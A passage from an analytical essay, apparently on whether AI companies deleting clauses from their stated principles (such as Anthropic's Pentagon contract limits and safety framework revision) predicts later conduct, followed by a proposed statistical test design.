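The department's behaviour is also evidence, because it would have had no reason to demand new wording if it had expected Anthropic to ignore the old. If Anthropic ever deletes these two limits, that will be much stronger evidence of a change in conduct than a company removing a broad ban it was already waiving for selected customers.

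The case does not show that Anthropic's written commitments bind it in general. The day Amodei met Hegseth, the company published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which dropped its famous promise to pause development unilaterally. Within three days it also accepted a heavy penalty to keep two other commitments, though the two decisions may be unrelated. One difference is that Anthropic could revise the framework alone, while the two commitments it kept were limits in a contract that the other party wanted removed.

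The limits also didn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Judge Lin's order left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. OpenAI signed a deal allowing "all lawful purposes" shortly after Anthropic refused. This is also a single case, which became famous because Anthropic held out. If another developer had quietly accepted the same demand, the public might never have learned that it once had such a limit.

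### How to test the inference

A better test would start with deletions from companies' principles and track what happens next. It would need a prediction with a date on it and a comparison group of companies that had the same text and kept it.

Researchers would first record which companies have a given clause, such as a ban on weapons work. Whenever a company deleted the clause, they would write down within days what they expected it to do, by when, and what would count as proof. The forecast would have to be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "Within 24 months, the company will announce a contract for targeting software or appear in public records as a party to one," rather than "The company will become more militaristic." They would make the same forecast, with the same deadline, for each company that kept the clause, and the people judging the outcomes should not know which companies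 had deleted it.

The choice of outcome matters because many claims about AI safety are hard to test clearly. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. It is easier to judge whether a company signed a contract, launched a product or skipped a test than whether it became "less safe".

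The two groups of companies should be similar in whatever a reader already knew about them, including size, existing government work and executives' public statements. Otherwise the test might show only that companies with military customers get more military contracts. Knowing about the deletion has to improve the reader's prediction of the later conduct, but the deletion doesn't have to cause that conduct.

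The researchers should also look at what the company did in the years before the deletion. If it was already doing what the clause forbade, the deletion made the text match existing practice and did not signal a later change. This may have been partly true of OpenAI's removal of its military ban.

Suppose 30% of the companies that deleted a clause went on to do what it had banned, compared with 15% of those that kept it. If deletions are rare, deleting the clause would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 as evidence that a company will do what the clause banned. That would be useful evidence, but far weaker than the ratio of 10 in the invented example of a company that cut its military ban and changed little else.

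Researchers would need about 120 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual level of statistical significance, and only twelve developers have published safety frameworks. They could count clauses instead, but clauses deleted in the same revision are not independent. If the difference were much larger, say 60% against 15%, about 15 companies in each group would be enough. A study in the next few years could therefore confirm that deletions are a strong warning sign, but it could easily miss a weaker link.

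Researchers would also miss any contract that both sides kept secret. A company that still publishes a ban has more reason to hide an exception to it than a company that has dropped the ban, so the test could make deletions look more predictive than they are.

Allmendinger and colleagues come closest to this design because they compare dated texts with later events at many companies, but they start from incidents rather than deletions. Zhu has a dated list of deletions but did not track the companies' conduct afterwards. Wang and colleagues examined conduct, but only among companies that had all made the same promises. None of the three recorded in advance what they expected a deletion to lead to.
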